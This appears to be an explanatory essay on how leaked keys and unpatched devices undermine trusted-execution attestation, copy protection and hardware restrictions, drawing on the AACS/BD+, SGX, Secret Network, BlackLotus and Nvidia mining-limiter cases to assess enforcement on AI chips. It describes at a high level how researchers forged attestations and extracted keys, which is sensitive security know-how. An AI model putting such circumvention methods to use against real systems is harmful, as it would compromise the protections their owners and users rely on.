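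To make a signature, the processor looks up values in a table, and a secret number determines which ones. The researchers first recorded what each table entry looked like when encrypted, then watched which entries the processor read. This gave them the secret number, which is k in the formula for the PlayStation 3's signatures, and they used it to calculate the private key. Intel's software exposed k through the memory, although its arithmetic, unlike that of Sony's software, was correct.

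The key the researchers took certifies the other attestation keys on an Intel machine. With it, they could certify their own keys and sign reports for any computer, including ones with no protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says that the attack took about 15 minutes and that Intel's checks gave a forged report containing nonsensical measurements their highest rating, "UpToDate".

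That rating is a serious problem for verifiers because they can't exclude the stolen key by requiring newer firmware. The key came from a machine that already met the strictest requirement.

Chuang and colleagues tried the attack on systems in real use. One was BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency system that handles millions of dollars a month. It relies on Intel's protection so that users don't have to trust the machines' operators. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could read BuilderNet's secrets and profit from advance knowledge of trades without being detected.

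On another network, Secret, all validators share one master key. The researchers obtained it by attacking the enclave on one machine directly, so they didn't need a forged attestation. Revoking that machine's attestation key afterwards wouldn't make the master key secret again.

The researchers also defeated Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which lets a graphics processor prove that it is protecting a customer's work. They used a forged Intel report to make an ordinary server look protected and presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, so they didn't need to extract an Nvidia key. They could then run the work on an unprotected graphics processor. Revoking the key behind the Nvidia report would do little good, because that chip hadn't leaked anything and an attacker could use a report from another chip.

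### What the chipmakers did

Like AMD, Intel said that its protections don't cover physical attacks of this kind. In its statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said it didn't plan to list the problem in the public catalogue of software and hardware vulnerabilities. It recommended an optional integrity check, available on some newer processors, that can help against Battering RAM's memory redirection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position for DDR5. Intel also told Chuang's group that a processor update could not change the memory encryption on existing chips.

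Intel nevertheless revoked the genuine Intel key that the researchers' public bot had used to sign forged attestations on request. Intel announced on its community forum that it had updated its revocation lists, and that verifiers using a list from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, 12 days after the attack became public, should reject the bot's reports. Intel didn't mention any wider replacement of keys in the notice.

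The bot was an especially easy case for Intel because anyone could request a forgery and see which key had signed it. An attacker who uses a stolen key only for their own machines leaves Intel much less evidence. Intel asks people to report keys they suspect, but a forgery looks genuine, so suspicion would have to come from other evidence, such as a verifier noticing one processor's key in use in two places at once.

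A revocation list also works only if verifiers download it. The researchers' sample checking tool came with a saved copy of the old list, and Intel warned that the tool would keep accepting the forgeries. PCs have a similar problem with the lists that block old startup software.

It's also unclear what to do with a processor once its key has leaked. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's forum, Elod asked whether an owner could get a new key and then lock the machine away. Elod worried about second-hand processors, because someone could extract a key months or years before selling the chip and use it later. A new key would help if the new owner kept attackers away from the machine, but not against the owner, who could repeat the attack on the new key.

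Many defenders therefore now list good keys instead of bad ones. Chuang and colleagues report that several networks now check whether a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors known to be in safe places. *TEE Anchor (2026)* proposes that organisations endorse machines to counter physical attacks, and Intel says owners can show which platforms they control by identifying the certificates they hold. A key stolen from a processor outside the list is then useless, even if nobody knows about the theft. Customers have to trust whoever keeps the list, as with the proposal for cloud providers to list their own AMD processors.

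The owner of an AI chip can't be trusted to guard it if the owner is under suspicion. *Attestable Audit (2026)*, which deals with checking software whose code is secret, argues that a neutral third party should host the attesting machine, and suggests cloud companies because they keep outsiders away from their servers. This would suit a developer who rents its chips, but a company or government with its own data centre would have to let someone else guard the hardware, or at least inspect it often enough to notice an interposer.

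## The race between new breaks and new keys

Revoking a leaked key helps only until attackers find another one. The companies behind high-definition film discs went through this cycle many times from 2007 onwards, so their record is useful for judging how much protection renewal can provide.

Ed Felten modelled the contest that year in Princeton CITP's blog series on AACS, which Blu-ray shared with its rival format, HD DVD.

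### How much the studios keep

The model covers only the protected value, which is the extra revenue studios would earn if nobody could break AACS, compared with what they would earn if it had no effect. This value could be negative, because copy protection also annoys paying customers. (Felten and Halderman couldn't play their own HD DVDs on their computers.) But then a sensible studio would leave the protection off.

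Felten assumes that studios release discs at a steady rate and that a disc's protected value declines from release day in proportion to e^(−t/L), where t is the disc's age in days, so most of the value comes in the first L days. Attackers compromise a new player every C days on average, and are equally likely to succeed on any day. They can then wipe out the remaining protected value of every disc already released. The AACS authority then blacklists the player, so attackers can't use it to break later discs.

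If both sides play as well as they can, the studios keep a share of roughly

C / (C + L)

The formula is easiest to derive for attackers who use every break immediately. If the next break comes T days after a disc's release, the disc has by then earned a fraction 1 − e^(−T/L) of its protected value. Averaging this over random values of T with a mean of C gives exactly C/(C + L).

Suppose L is 90 days. If attackers need 30 days to compromise a player, the studios keep 30/120, or 25%. If attackers need 360 days, the studios keep 360/450, or 80%. Felten expected C to be weeks and L to be months, which would be bad for AACS.

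### Why attackers hold keys back

Attackers do slightly better if they wait after a blacklisting before using a new break, a pause that Felten calls the release window. At first, only a few discs are on sale that the old key can't open, so a new key would do little damage until more come out. With C = 30 and L = 90, a rough calculation that ignores spare keys suggests waiting about 24 days after each blacklisting, which lowers the studios' share from 25% to 23%.

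Halderman gave another reason for secrecy in an earlier post in Princeton CITP's series. If the authority traces a leak of title keys to one player and blacklists it, the attackers no longer have a reason to keep the player's own keys secret, and can publish them to open every disc already sold. The authority may therefore prefer to tolerate a slow leak, and attackers can release title keys just slowly enough that it doesn't act.

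### Objections to the model

Readers questioned most of Felten's assumptions. One pointed out that no film on Billboard's list of the ten best-selling DVDs had been there for more than five weeks, which suggested that L was two or three weeks. With L = 21 and C = 30, the studios' share rises to 59%.

By contrast, Metzger (2007) argues in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, that even a slow leak of keys would defeat two of the studios' other aims for AACS. Studios wanted to enforce different prices in different regions and to resell people the same films in a later format, and both aims need protection that lasts for years.

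On the same list, Ian G (2007), in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, objected that revenue doesn't normally fall much when someone announces a crack, and gave DVDs as the example. This partly misses the point, because the formula covers only the extra revenue from protection. One of Felten's readers put the objection better, pointing out that attackers had broken DVD encryption so completely that C was zero, which should have made it worthless under the formula, yet studios kept using it. Encryption that takes some trouble to get around presumably still deters a lot of people, so studios may keep some of the extra revenue even if attackers break every new key.

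The model also treats each side as a single player with one simple aim. Felten's attacker wants to cost the studios as much as possible, but some real attackers wanted to watch their own discs, some enjoyed the puzzle, and at least one company, SlySoft, sold copying software. SlySoft's customers expected its program to work on new discs, so it had good reason to keep a key ready for release day. The studios' interests also conflicted. A studio about to release a blockbuster would want a leaked key blacklisted, but one whose film the attackers hadn't yet decrypted might fear that blacklisting would provoke them into publishing everything.

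### The 2007 record

In January 2007 websites listed title keys for about fifty HD DVDs, roughly a third of those on sale at Amazon, according to Princeton CITP. The keys came from WinDVD, a PC player program that left them in memory after playing a disc. In mid-February Arnezami published the key that opened every existing disc, and later that month WinDVD's own player keys appeared online.

AACS LA, the licensing body, had the software makers send out new versions with new keys before blacklisting WinDVD, so that honest users could still play new discs. Its *Response to Reports of Attacks on AACS Technology* (16 April 2007) told customers to get the new keys through an online update.

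In *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (Princeton CITP, 2007), Felten attributed the delay to the months needed to restructure the player software. New keys are quick to issue, but unless the makers restructured the software, attackers could extract them by repeating their earlier work. A reader disagreed, saying that commercial tools made the restructuring easy and that the delay came from coordinating studios, software companies and disc factories. Felten guessed that attackers would need about three weeks to extract keys from the new software. If they were consistently that fast, the authority would be nearly as well off leaving the old keys valid.

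The licence agreement also slowed revocation. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again*, by Halderman, explains that player manufacturers were entitled to 90 days' notice before the authority blacklisted their keys. The first discs to exclude the leaked keys were therefore due on Tuesday 22 May, about three months after the first player keys leaked. Customers who got copies early confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked.

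On 17 May, Antigua-based SlySoft released a version of its AnyDVD HD program that copied the new discs. Engadget's *Newest AACS circumvented* (2007) reported that someone had already demonstrated it on an early copy of the *Matrix* trilogy. Halderman concluded that SlySoft had taken a key from a different player and kept it secret until the authority had blacklisted all the others. On 23 May, a commenter on Princeton's blog posted a new key of the kind Arnezami had found.

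The authority now had to give another 90 days' notice. Halderman thought it might negotiate a shorter period, but making new disc masters and shipping the discs would still take at least several weeks.

Felten's model has no such delay, and adding one makes the result much worse for the studios. While an old key still opens new discs, attackers lose nothing by keeping the next one in reserve. If they need 30 days on average to find a key and the authority needs 90 to retire one, the chance that they have a replacement in time is

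1 − e^(−90/30) = 95%

Even if attackers need 360 days on average to find a key, they have a 22% chance of finding another during the 90-day wait. The wait gave them plenty of time to find spare keys, although Felten had told a reader that they would rarely have any because they would have to find several in unusually quick succession.

Attackers elsewhere seem to have had the same idea. A reader of Felten's post recalled that the makers of add-on chips for Microsoft's first Xbox kept several techniques unpublished for a long time.

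### Later AACS keys

AACS discs carry a version number for the block of data that determines which players can read them. Some numbers never appeared on a disc. For several of the others, the dates are known at least roughly:

| Version | First discs | First known break | Time protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | About 10 months, though some title keys leaked earlier |
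| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | None |
| 4 | Autumn 2007 | 30 October 2007 | Unclear |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | None |
| 9 | About 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | Up to 6½ months |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | Up to 6 months |

The version 4 break was incomplete at first. CDRinfo's *AnyDVD Bypasses Latest AACS Protection* reported that SlySoft could handle some of the discs and had promised to support the rest in a later release.

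The long periods for versions 9 and 12 are probably misleading, because the dates come from public forums and SlySoft didn't publish its keys. On 29 December 2008 the company said its program could decrypt "all commercial Blu-ray releases", according to BetaNews' *AnyDVD claims it defeats protection on latest BD+ discs* (2008). If that was true, version 12 lasted less than three months against anyone who bought the software.

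The authority kept issuing new versions and had reached number 78 by August 2022. It also used trade policy against SlySoft, asking the US government in February 2016 to put Antigua on a watch list of countries that fail to protect intellectual property. SlySoft closed that month, citing new regulatory requirements. A successor called RedFox carried on from Belize until June 2024.

### Security code on every disc

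Blacklisting a single player achieves little if attackers can buy another of the same model and repeat the attack cheaply. Finney (2007) replied to this worry on the cryptography mailing list, in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, saying that it depended on the attack, since someone might have to unsolder the chips in each player. Blacklisting individual players works if m in the cost formula is high. If m is low, the authority has to blacklist the whole model, including honest customers' players.

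Self-Protecting Digital Content, a proposal by Kocher and colleagues, was meant to avoid that choice. Each film's disc carries its own small security program, which runs on a simple standard virtual machine in every player. The program can block playback, check whether somebody has tampered with the player, or repair a known flaw. If attackers defeat one film's program, the studio can write a different one for the next film.

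*Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005), by the security firm Independent Security Evaluators, compared AACS with a second protection system and concluded that adding the second system to AACS would be a considerable improvement. The firm still called the added protection time-limited. The second system was meant to make attackers start again with each film and to delay them through the first few weeks after release, when piracy does the most financial damage.

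The firm also described how the system could fail completely. An attacker who extracted a player's keys and imitated the player perfectly in software could get past any program on any disc. The firm considered this extremely unlikely if manufacturers were careful, because the imitation would have to match details such as the player's timing. If the imitation was imperfect, the next film's program could test for whatever was missing.

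Blu-ray adopted the design under the name BD+. Before pressing a disc, the studio overwrote parts of the film with random data. The disc's program contained the missing parts and released them only after checking the player.

The first BD+ discs came out in October 2007. In July, an industry analyst had predicted that nobody was likely to break the system for ten years, according to TechNewsWorld. SlySoft announced a break in early November, but the copies played only under certain conditions. BetaNews' *SlySoft's AnyDVD cracks BD+...again* (2008) reported a working version on 19 March. Bender (2008) noted in *SlySoft cracks first generation BD+ encryption schemes* that the newest BD+ film, *Hitman*, was still fully protected.

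SlySoft said it had planned to release the program in December. HITB's *Blu-ray's Reward* (2008) reports that the company claimed to have kept the break secret until it was sure that Blu-ray had beaten HD DVD. BD+ had helped attract studios to Blu-ray, so an earlier announcement might have helped HD DVD. If SlySoft was telling the truth, the first version of BD+ lasted about two months, although it appeared to last five.

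| BD+ version | First seen | SlySoft could copy it | Time protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | October 2007 | 19 March 2008 | 5 months |
| Second | May 2008 | Later in 2008 | Several months |
| Third, with several variants | Early November 2008 | 29 December 2008 | About 8 weeks |
| Fourth | 13 February 2009 | 19 March 2009, for some films | 5 weeks or more |

Volunteers on the Doom9 forum had meanwhile written their own version of the virtual machine, and by November 2008 they could play the early BD+ discs with it, though newer discs still took more work. This was close to the failure that Independent Security Evaluators had thought very unlikely. Several other companies were selling BD+ copying software by 2010, and a free version followed in 2013.

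The studios couldn't always respond as fast as the design allowed. According to CDRinfo, the manufacturer of a suspect player had to confirm the hack before a studio could release code against it. Studios could run code directly on the player's processor, the most powerful countermeasure, only after showing that simpler code wouldn't work.

Whether BD+ was a failure depends on L. A film released on the first day of a version that lasted 34 days would have kept 80% of its protected value if L was 21 days, but only 31% if L was 90 days. By its designers' standard of a few weeks of protection per film, BD+ did fairly well for a year and a half, but it could not keep films locked permanently.

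### Applying the model to AI chips

None of these writers was discussing AI chips, so applying their results to chips is an inference. A disc that someone has already bought may be the useful comparison. Blacklisting never protected those discs, just as a fix doesn't protect a chip whose owner refuses it.

A compromised disc player is easier to deal with than a compromised AI chip. Schneier explains in *AACS Cracked?* that keeping the player offline doesn't protect it from revocation, because newly pressed discs won't play on it. An AI chip can keep computing without anything like a new disc.

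Felten's formula still applies to a chip that never gets a fix, if C is the average time from delivery to a break and L is the time over which the chip's computing loses most of its value. L is probably years instead of months. With C = 360 days and L = 1,095 days (three years), the restrictions hold for only 25% of the chip's value. The maker can install the fix on new chips at the factory, just as new discs got new keys, but a delivered chip is protected again only if the fix reaches it. If a fix reached every chip 90 days after each break, and the next break again took 360 days on average, the restrictions would hold about 80% of the time.

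Metzger thought revocation suited satellite television better than discs, partly because viewers who lose their keys can't retrieve last month's programmes. Offline licences would put a chip's owner in a similar position to those viewers.

The 80% figure also depends on the maker learning of each break immediately. The AACS authority learned from SlySoft's sales that another key had leaked, but if a hostile owner keeps a break secret, the 90 days might never begin.

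## Why outdated devices stay trusted

Attackers can keep exploiting unpatched devices after the maker releases a fix, for as long as a verifier accepts those devices. The verifier might be a film service, a cloud customer or a cryptocurrency network. It has to choose between losing the customers who own unpatched devices and risking the loss of any secrets it sends to those devices.

Suppose a video service has a million customers whose devices all hold the same secret key. If 90% of the devices are unpatched on the day a flaw becomes public, the service would lose 900,000 customers by refusing them. A year later perhaps 5% are unpatched, and it would lose 50,000. The risk of accepting unpatched devices has hardly changed, because an attacker needs only one and can buy it second-hand. The case for refusing them therefore gets stronger with time, yet some services never do.

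### How Intel restores trust in SGX

SGX, Intel's system of protected memory areas called enclaves, has a well-documented recovery process. As with AMD's version keys, a processor's attestation depends on the version numbers of its microcode and other components. After somebody finds a flaw, recovery takes four steps:

1. Intel writes new microcode.
2. Computer and motherboard makers build it into a new BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC.
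3. The owner installs the BIOS and restarts the machine.
4. Intel changes the data for judging attestations, so that the old version counts as out of date.

The second step is needed because SGX is supposed to withstand a malicious operating system. Intel therefore couldn't rely on Windows or Linux to load the new microcode, and used the BIOS instead. Manufacturers have to test each BIOS release on each product, since a bad one can leave a computer unable to start. Owners often have to install the release by hand.

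Until the fourth step, an unpatched machine gets the same rating as before the flaw became public. Intel delays this step on purpose. In its technical notes on attestation, Intel warns that marking machines out of date immediately could deny service to a large percentage of a company's users.

Under the original system, every verifier sent attestations to Intel's server, so Intel had to choose one grace period for everybody. According to Intel, some software companies wanted a longer period, some a shorter one and some none, and its default satisfied most of them. During the grace period, honest owners could update their devices, but attackers could also use a published attack.

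### How long the fixes took

van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, a study better known as SGX.Fail, measured the second step. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. The manufacturers' release notes were generally unhelpful, so the researchers searched the files themselves for Intel's microcode. They found about 173,000 microcode updates, of which about 5,300 were the first fix on a particular product for a serious SGX flaw.

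For six such flaws, researchers counted the days between publication and each manufacturer's fix. HP's median was 25 days, Lenovo's was 125, and the median across the six manufacturers was 52. Some products had a fix before the flaw became public, while others waited many months. The researchers compare this with a study of ordinary software in which 78.8% of flaws had a fix by the day of publication.

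The 52-day figure probably understates the problem, because it leaves out products that never got a fix. It may also overstate some delays, since manufacturers sometimes deleted old updates, which could make a first fix look later than it was. The researchers couldn't see when owners installed the updates, and they suspected that many never did.

The survey lists nine attacks from 2018 to 2022 that required new microcode, and eight of them affected Intel's Skylake processors from 2015. If each wait lasted 52 days, the owner of a typical Skylake machine would have spent 416 days of those five years waiting for fixes to published flaws, or somewhat less if the waits overlapped.

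Intel's own step, marking unpatched machines as out of date, could take longer than the manufacturers'. On 9 August 2022 researchers published ÆPIC Leak, an attack that let whoever controlled a computer read secrets out of its enclaves. They had told Intel about it the previous December. Intel planned to start marking unpatched machines by 7 March 2023, 210 days after publication. When van Schaik's group complained, Intel moved the date to 29 November 2022 for some machines and January 2023 for some popular servers and desktops. Even the earlier date gave attackers 112 days after publication to use the attack on unpatched machines before Intel started marking them as out of date.

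Intel had already postponed enforcement of another set of fixes that year, from July 2022 to a target of no later than 18 April 2023. It cited feedback from partners and faults on some of the affected products, but said the faults didn't make the fixes less effective against the flaws.

### PowerDVD

CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only PC program licensed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. These discs use AACS2, the successor to the copy protection on ordinary Blu-rays, and PowerDVD kept its AACS2 keys in an SGX enclave. CyberLink's server checked a computer's attestation before sending it the keys, but sent them even when Intel's service reported that the machine was out of date.

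Van Schaik's group extracted an attestation key from an unpatched laptop processor using Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018. They used the key to make an ordinary program pass as CyberLink's enclave, and the server sent that program its player keys. The researchers could then play an unmodified disc on a Linux computer without SGX. They considered AACS2 itself well designed, but it failed because it depended on SGX.

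CyberLink had the information it needed to refuse these machines, so accepting them was a commercial choice. The choice is understandable because few PCs had SGX to begin with, and people who buy film discs may not know what a BIOS is. Intel was also dropping SGX from its PC processors, and some older processors could no longer get a fully trusted rating. The researchers' website, *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*, predicted that CyberLink would keep accepting outdated machines.

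As a compromise, the researchers suggested that CyberLink divide its customers into small groups, each with its own key. If a pirated film appeared, CyberLink could use AACS2's tracing feature to find the group that leaked it and revoke only that group's key. CyberLink could then keep serving outdated computers, and a break would expose much less.

### The Secret Network

The Secret Network is a cryptocurrency system that hides its users' transactions. It launched this feature in September 2020 and had a market value of about $150 million by October 2022. Every participating computer, or node, stored the same master seed in an SGX enclave. Because the network had never changed the seed, anyone who had it could decrypt every transaction since the launch.

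Unlike CyberLink, the network tried to refuse vulnerable machines, but Intel's service still rated them as trusted. The researchers bought a server vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak, registered it as a node and extracted the seed. Nodes that proposed new transactions had to put up about $35,100, but other nodes also received the seed, and *SGX.Fail* reports that registering one cost less than a dollar. The researchers tested the seed only on their own transactions.

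The network's developers were also partly at fault. They wrote in the documentation that nodes had to use a type of server hardware that the community believed was safe from ÆPIC Leak. But some servers of that type were vulnerable, and the network accepted other machines too.

The researchers reported the problem to the developers on 1 October, and by 4 October the network had stopped registering new nodes. Registration reopened on 2 November for processors without the flaw. Attestation reports already contained a group number that identified the processor type and microcode version. Intel didn't publish what the numbers meant, but it helped the developers work out which ones to block. A verifier with that information could have refused vulnerable machines from the first day.

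Stopping registration couldn't recover copies of the seed that the network had already sent out. Anyone who registered a vulnerable machine in the 56 days between 9 August and 4 October had a copy, and could extract it months or years later without contacting the network again. The developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. The estimate excludes attackers who had got the seed onto a vulnerable machine without registering it.

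The break compromised users' privacy but generally didn't let an attacker steal their money. The developers planned to switch to a new seed, which would protect only later transactions. Researchers obtained the network's master key again with the memory-bus attacks of 2025. A network like this needs a way to replace its secrets routinely.

Genkin and Garman blamed much of the trouble in the Secret Network and CyberLink cases on Intel's use of a single service for both. The Secret Network needed the service to reject outdated devices immediately, while CyberLink's customers needed a long time to update.

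### What Intel changed

Intel has since let verifiers judge attestations themselves, using signed data that lists the acceptable version numbers. Verifiers can choose their own grace period. By August 2023 they could also request "early" data, which Intel releases on the day a flaw becomes public. With this option, the Secret Network could have started refusing vulnerable machines on 9 August 2022.

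For verifiers that don't ask for early data, the wait has grown much longer. In August 2023 Intel put it at six to eight weeks. According to *Act now* (Beekman, 2025), a post for the security company Fortanix, outdated data stayed valid for up to six months after the March 2024 disclosures and for 12 months after those of November 2024. Intel has kept the 12-month gap. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's forum, confirms that verifiers get the later, "standard" data by default.

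The dates below come from Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* and, for the first row, its older *Software Security Guidance*. TDX is a related Intel technology that protects whole virtual machines.

| Recovery | Early data | Standard data |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 November 2024 | 12 November 2025 |
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

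In December 2026, a verifier using the default data therefore still accepts machines without the TDX fixes from February.

Having two valid sets of data also created a new weakness. Both carry Intel's signature, and Beekman points out that a verifier relying only on that signature couldn't tell which was newer. A cloud company could delay security updates for a year, and its customers couldn't detect it. Fortanix reported this in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing signed numbers that identify the current data. Fortanix sells attestation services, so it has an interest in making the problem sound urgent, but Intel's published dates support its account.

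Some updates are now easier to install because they don't require a new BIOS. The operating system can load the new microcode, shut down all enclaves and refresh the version number included in attestation reports. Fixes for other flaws, including several from August 2025, still require a new BIOS.

Early data can contain mistakes. *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, by Scott_R_Intel, reports that in May 2025 Intel's data required a BIOS update on some machines for which the easier method should have been enough. A verifier that applied the data strictly would have rejected machines that had the fix. This is a reasonable argument for waiting a few weeks to apply new data, but hardly for waiting a year.

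Intel can also retire old processors. After regular updates end, it may offer extended servicing for a fee. Once a processor reaches the end of its servicing lifetime, Intel stops checking it for flaws, and from the next recovery it no longer has any positive rating in the newest data. Verifiers on the default setting will presumably keep accepting these processors for up to another year.

### Microsoft and BlackLotus

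Microsoft has taken even longer to block old versions of the Windows boot manager, the program that starts Windows. The BlackLotus malware reinstalls an old, validly signed boot manager with a known flaw and exploits that flaw to take control before Windows loads.

A PC's firmware keeps a list of certificates it trusts and another of what it must refuse. In May 2023 Microsoft released a policy that blocked vulnerable boot managers by version number, and put those the policy didn't cover on the refusal list. Microsoft then found several ways around this protection. The Microsoft blog post *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers* (SochiOgbuanya, 2024) announced a more drastic plan to revoke the 2011 certificate that all existing boot managers relied on.

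The new procedure has four steps. The PC first adds a replacement certificate from 2023 to its trusted list, then installs a boot manager signed under it, and then blocks the 2011 certificate. If it blocked the old certificate first, it couldn't start Windows. In the last step, the firmware stores a minimum security version number, which newer boot managers check before they run. Older boot managers lack this check, so the PC has to block them through their certificate.

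Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) gives the schedule, which the company has revised several times:

| Date | Phase |
|---|---|
| 9 May 2023 | First protections, which administrators turn on by hand |
| 11 July 2023 | Simpler steps for turning them on |
| 9 April 2024 | Testing of the plan to revoke the 2011 certificate |
| 9 July 2024 | Organisations can start deploying it widely |
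| Not announced | Windows revokes the certificate automatically |

Microsoft has promised at least six months' notice before the last phase, when revocation becomes automatic. It had given none by August 2026, so that phase can't start before February 2027, almost four years after the first protections.

Most of Microsoft's reasons are technical. Revoking the certificate also blocks existing recovery drives, installation discs and servers that start PCs over a network. An organisation can't switch such a server to the new boot manager until every PC that starts from the server trusts the new certificate. Some PCs have firmware bugs that make the update fail. Microsoft had to block the update on certain HP computers, devices with Qualcomm firmware and machines running Symantec's disk encryption. Some VMware virtual machines failed to start after the update. Microsoft says it can't test every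 combination of hardware and firmware.

Microsoft's four 2011 certificates expired between June and October 2026, according to Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*. PCs without the 2023 replacements still start but no longer get fixes for their startup software. They also still accept software signed under the old certificates, so expiry doesn't replace revocation. Some owners can't get the new certificates yet and have to look for new firmware from the manufacturer, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft pauses Secure Boot certificate updates on some Windows 11 PCs*, from the summer of 2026.

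A hostile owner could undo even full revocation. Reformatting the disk doesn't remove the revocation, but Microsoft advises people whose PC won't start to turn off Secure Boot and reset its keys to the factory settings, which restores trust in the old certificate. The reset is a sensible repair for honest owners, who are the people the BlackLotus bootkit threatens, so Microsoft has little reason to remove it.

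### Streaming to discontinued phones

Video services faced CyberLink's choice on a larger scale. In *WideLeak* (2022), Patat, Sabt and Fouque tested how ten streaming apps used Widevine, Google's system for protecting streamed video. Most of the apps still played films on one test phone, a Nexus 5 that had received its last Android update in 2016. The researchers recovered unprotected video from many of the services, including Netflix.

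They got this video at less than high definition because services commonly reserve sharper versions for devices with stronger protection. Limiting the quality is another way out of the verifier's dilemma, since the service keeps the customer with the old phone, and an attacker who breaks the phone gets a less valuable copy.

### Technical delays and commercial choices

There are technical reasons to delay withdrawing trust from outdated devices if no fix exists yet, or if installing the fix would stop honest owners' devices from working. Once a safe fix is available and the verifier can tell which devices lack it, continuing to trust those devices is a choice.

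| Delay | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' BIOS releases | Median of 52 days | Technical, but with large differences between companies |
| Intel's first recovery date for ÆPIC Leak | 112 days | Mostly commercial |
| CyberLink's acceptance of outdated PCs | No end date | Commercial |
| Intel's default verification data | 12 months | Commercial |
| Microsoft's automatic revocation | At least 3 years and 9 months | Mostly technical |
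| Streaming to discontinued phones | Years | Commercial |

The first two rows are the most debatable. Manufacturers need to test a BIOS, but HP's median was 100 days shorter than Lenovo's. Differences between their products may explain part of that gap, and the priority each company gave the work probably explains some of the rest. With ÆPIC Leak, Intel brought its date forward by more than three months after outside researchers complained, so it could have set an earlier date from the start. The 12-month default is a clearer case, because Intel released the same data on the first day that becomes standard after a year.

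The commercial choices were not necessarily bad for the companies that made them. CyberLink's customers wanted to watch films, and a leaked key mostly harmed the studios. A verifier for AI chips would deal with far fewer owners, most of them with professional staff, so it could allow a few weeks for testing and then enforce a deadline. But if the chipmaker is the verifier, it would have to cut off some of its largest customers.

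## Making a hostile owner install an update

Withdrawing trust from an outdated device pressures its owner to update only if the owner needs something from outside, such as new films, online games or cloud customers who check the firmware version.

An AI chip running its owner's own software offline needs none of these. The owner might want a new release for its speed, but can refuse it if it also fixes a vulnerability the owner values more.

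Governments and chipmakers have some legal and commercial leverage over chip owners. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future exports. These measures may work on a company that plans to buy more chips, but they are unlikely to work on a smuggler, who has no warranty and didn't seek export approval in the first place.

For owners like that, the chip itself would have to withhold something. The nearest precedent is a restriction Nvidia put on graphics cards in 2021.

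### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. Mining means repeating a calculation with different guesses, and a card's *hash rate* is the number of guesses it makes per second. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the drivers for its next card, the RTX 3060, would recognise Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half. It offered miners a separate line of cards without display outputs.

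Nvidia was confident that its limit on cryptocurrency mining would hold. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* quotes the company's statement that "End users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver." The driver, the chip and the card's firmware (its BIOS) checked one another in what Nvidia called a secure handshake. Nvidia gave few details, but the card accepted only drivers and BIOS files that Nvidia had signed, so a miner couldn't simply edit the limit out.

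Nvidia itself released an official driver without the RTX 3060's full mining limit, so miners didn't have to remove it themselves. The card went on sale on 25 February 2021, and the driver was out by 16 March. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that Nvidia had left internal development code in version 470.05, a release for developers and Windows testers. The card accepted this driver because its signature was genuine. The driver had no expiry date, and Nvidia couldn't recall the copies. Every earlier RTX 3060 driver had included the limit, so before this release miners had no old version to go back to.

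The mistake didn't remove every restriction. The driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some other checks still worked, such as one on the type of connection between the card and the computer. But an unrestricted card could earn about $5 a day. One of Smith's readers asked why a miner would ever install a newer driver, since mining doesn't need the latest features. Miners had no equivalent of the new games that lead gamers to update, and the owner of an AI chip is in much the same position.

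Nvidia responded by changing the RTX 3060 cards it had yet to make. From mid-May, new cards required driver 466.27 or later. Smith's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) makes an educated guess that Nvidia burned fuses in the chip to block older BIOS versions, that the new BIOS blocked older drivers, and that the new driver enforced the limit. The revised cards also had a different device ID, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms Upgraded GeForce RTX Anti-Crypto Mining Limiter Coming In Mid-May*, and this may have been enough to keep older drivers from recognising them.

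The driver numbers also show why a security version number has to be separate from the release number. Nvidia was developing two branches at once, so the repaired driver was numbered 466.27 and the faulty one 470.05. A card that refused anything numbered below 466.27 would have accepted the faulty driver.

Owners of the first RTX 3060 cards could keep using driver 470.05. Later in May, Nvidia extended the mining limit to three more models, and Wuebbling promised in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that it would apply only to newly made cards. This was fair to existing customers, and it meant Nvidia never had to find out whether they would install an update that halved their mining income.

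The second version of the limit lasted longer. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that the mining company NiceHash reached 70% of full speed in August 2021 and 100% on most models in May 2022. Other miners mined Ethereum and a second currency at the same time, which let them earn something from the capacity the limit held back. Later in May, NiceHash released software that reached 90% on the newest cards. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that it required a recent Nvidia driver, version 512.15 or higher. Forcing users of that software to update would therefore have achieved nothing until Nvidia had a fix.
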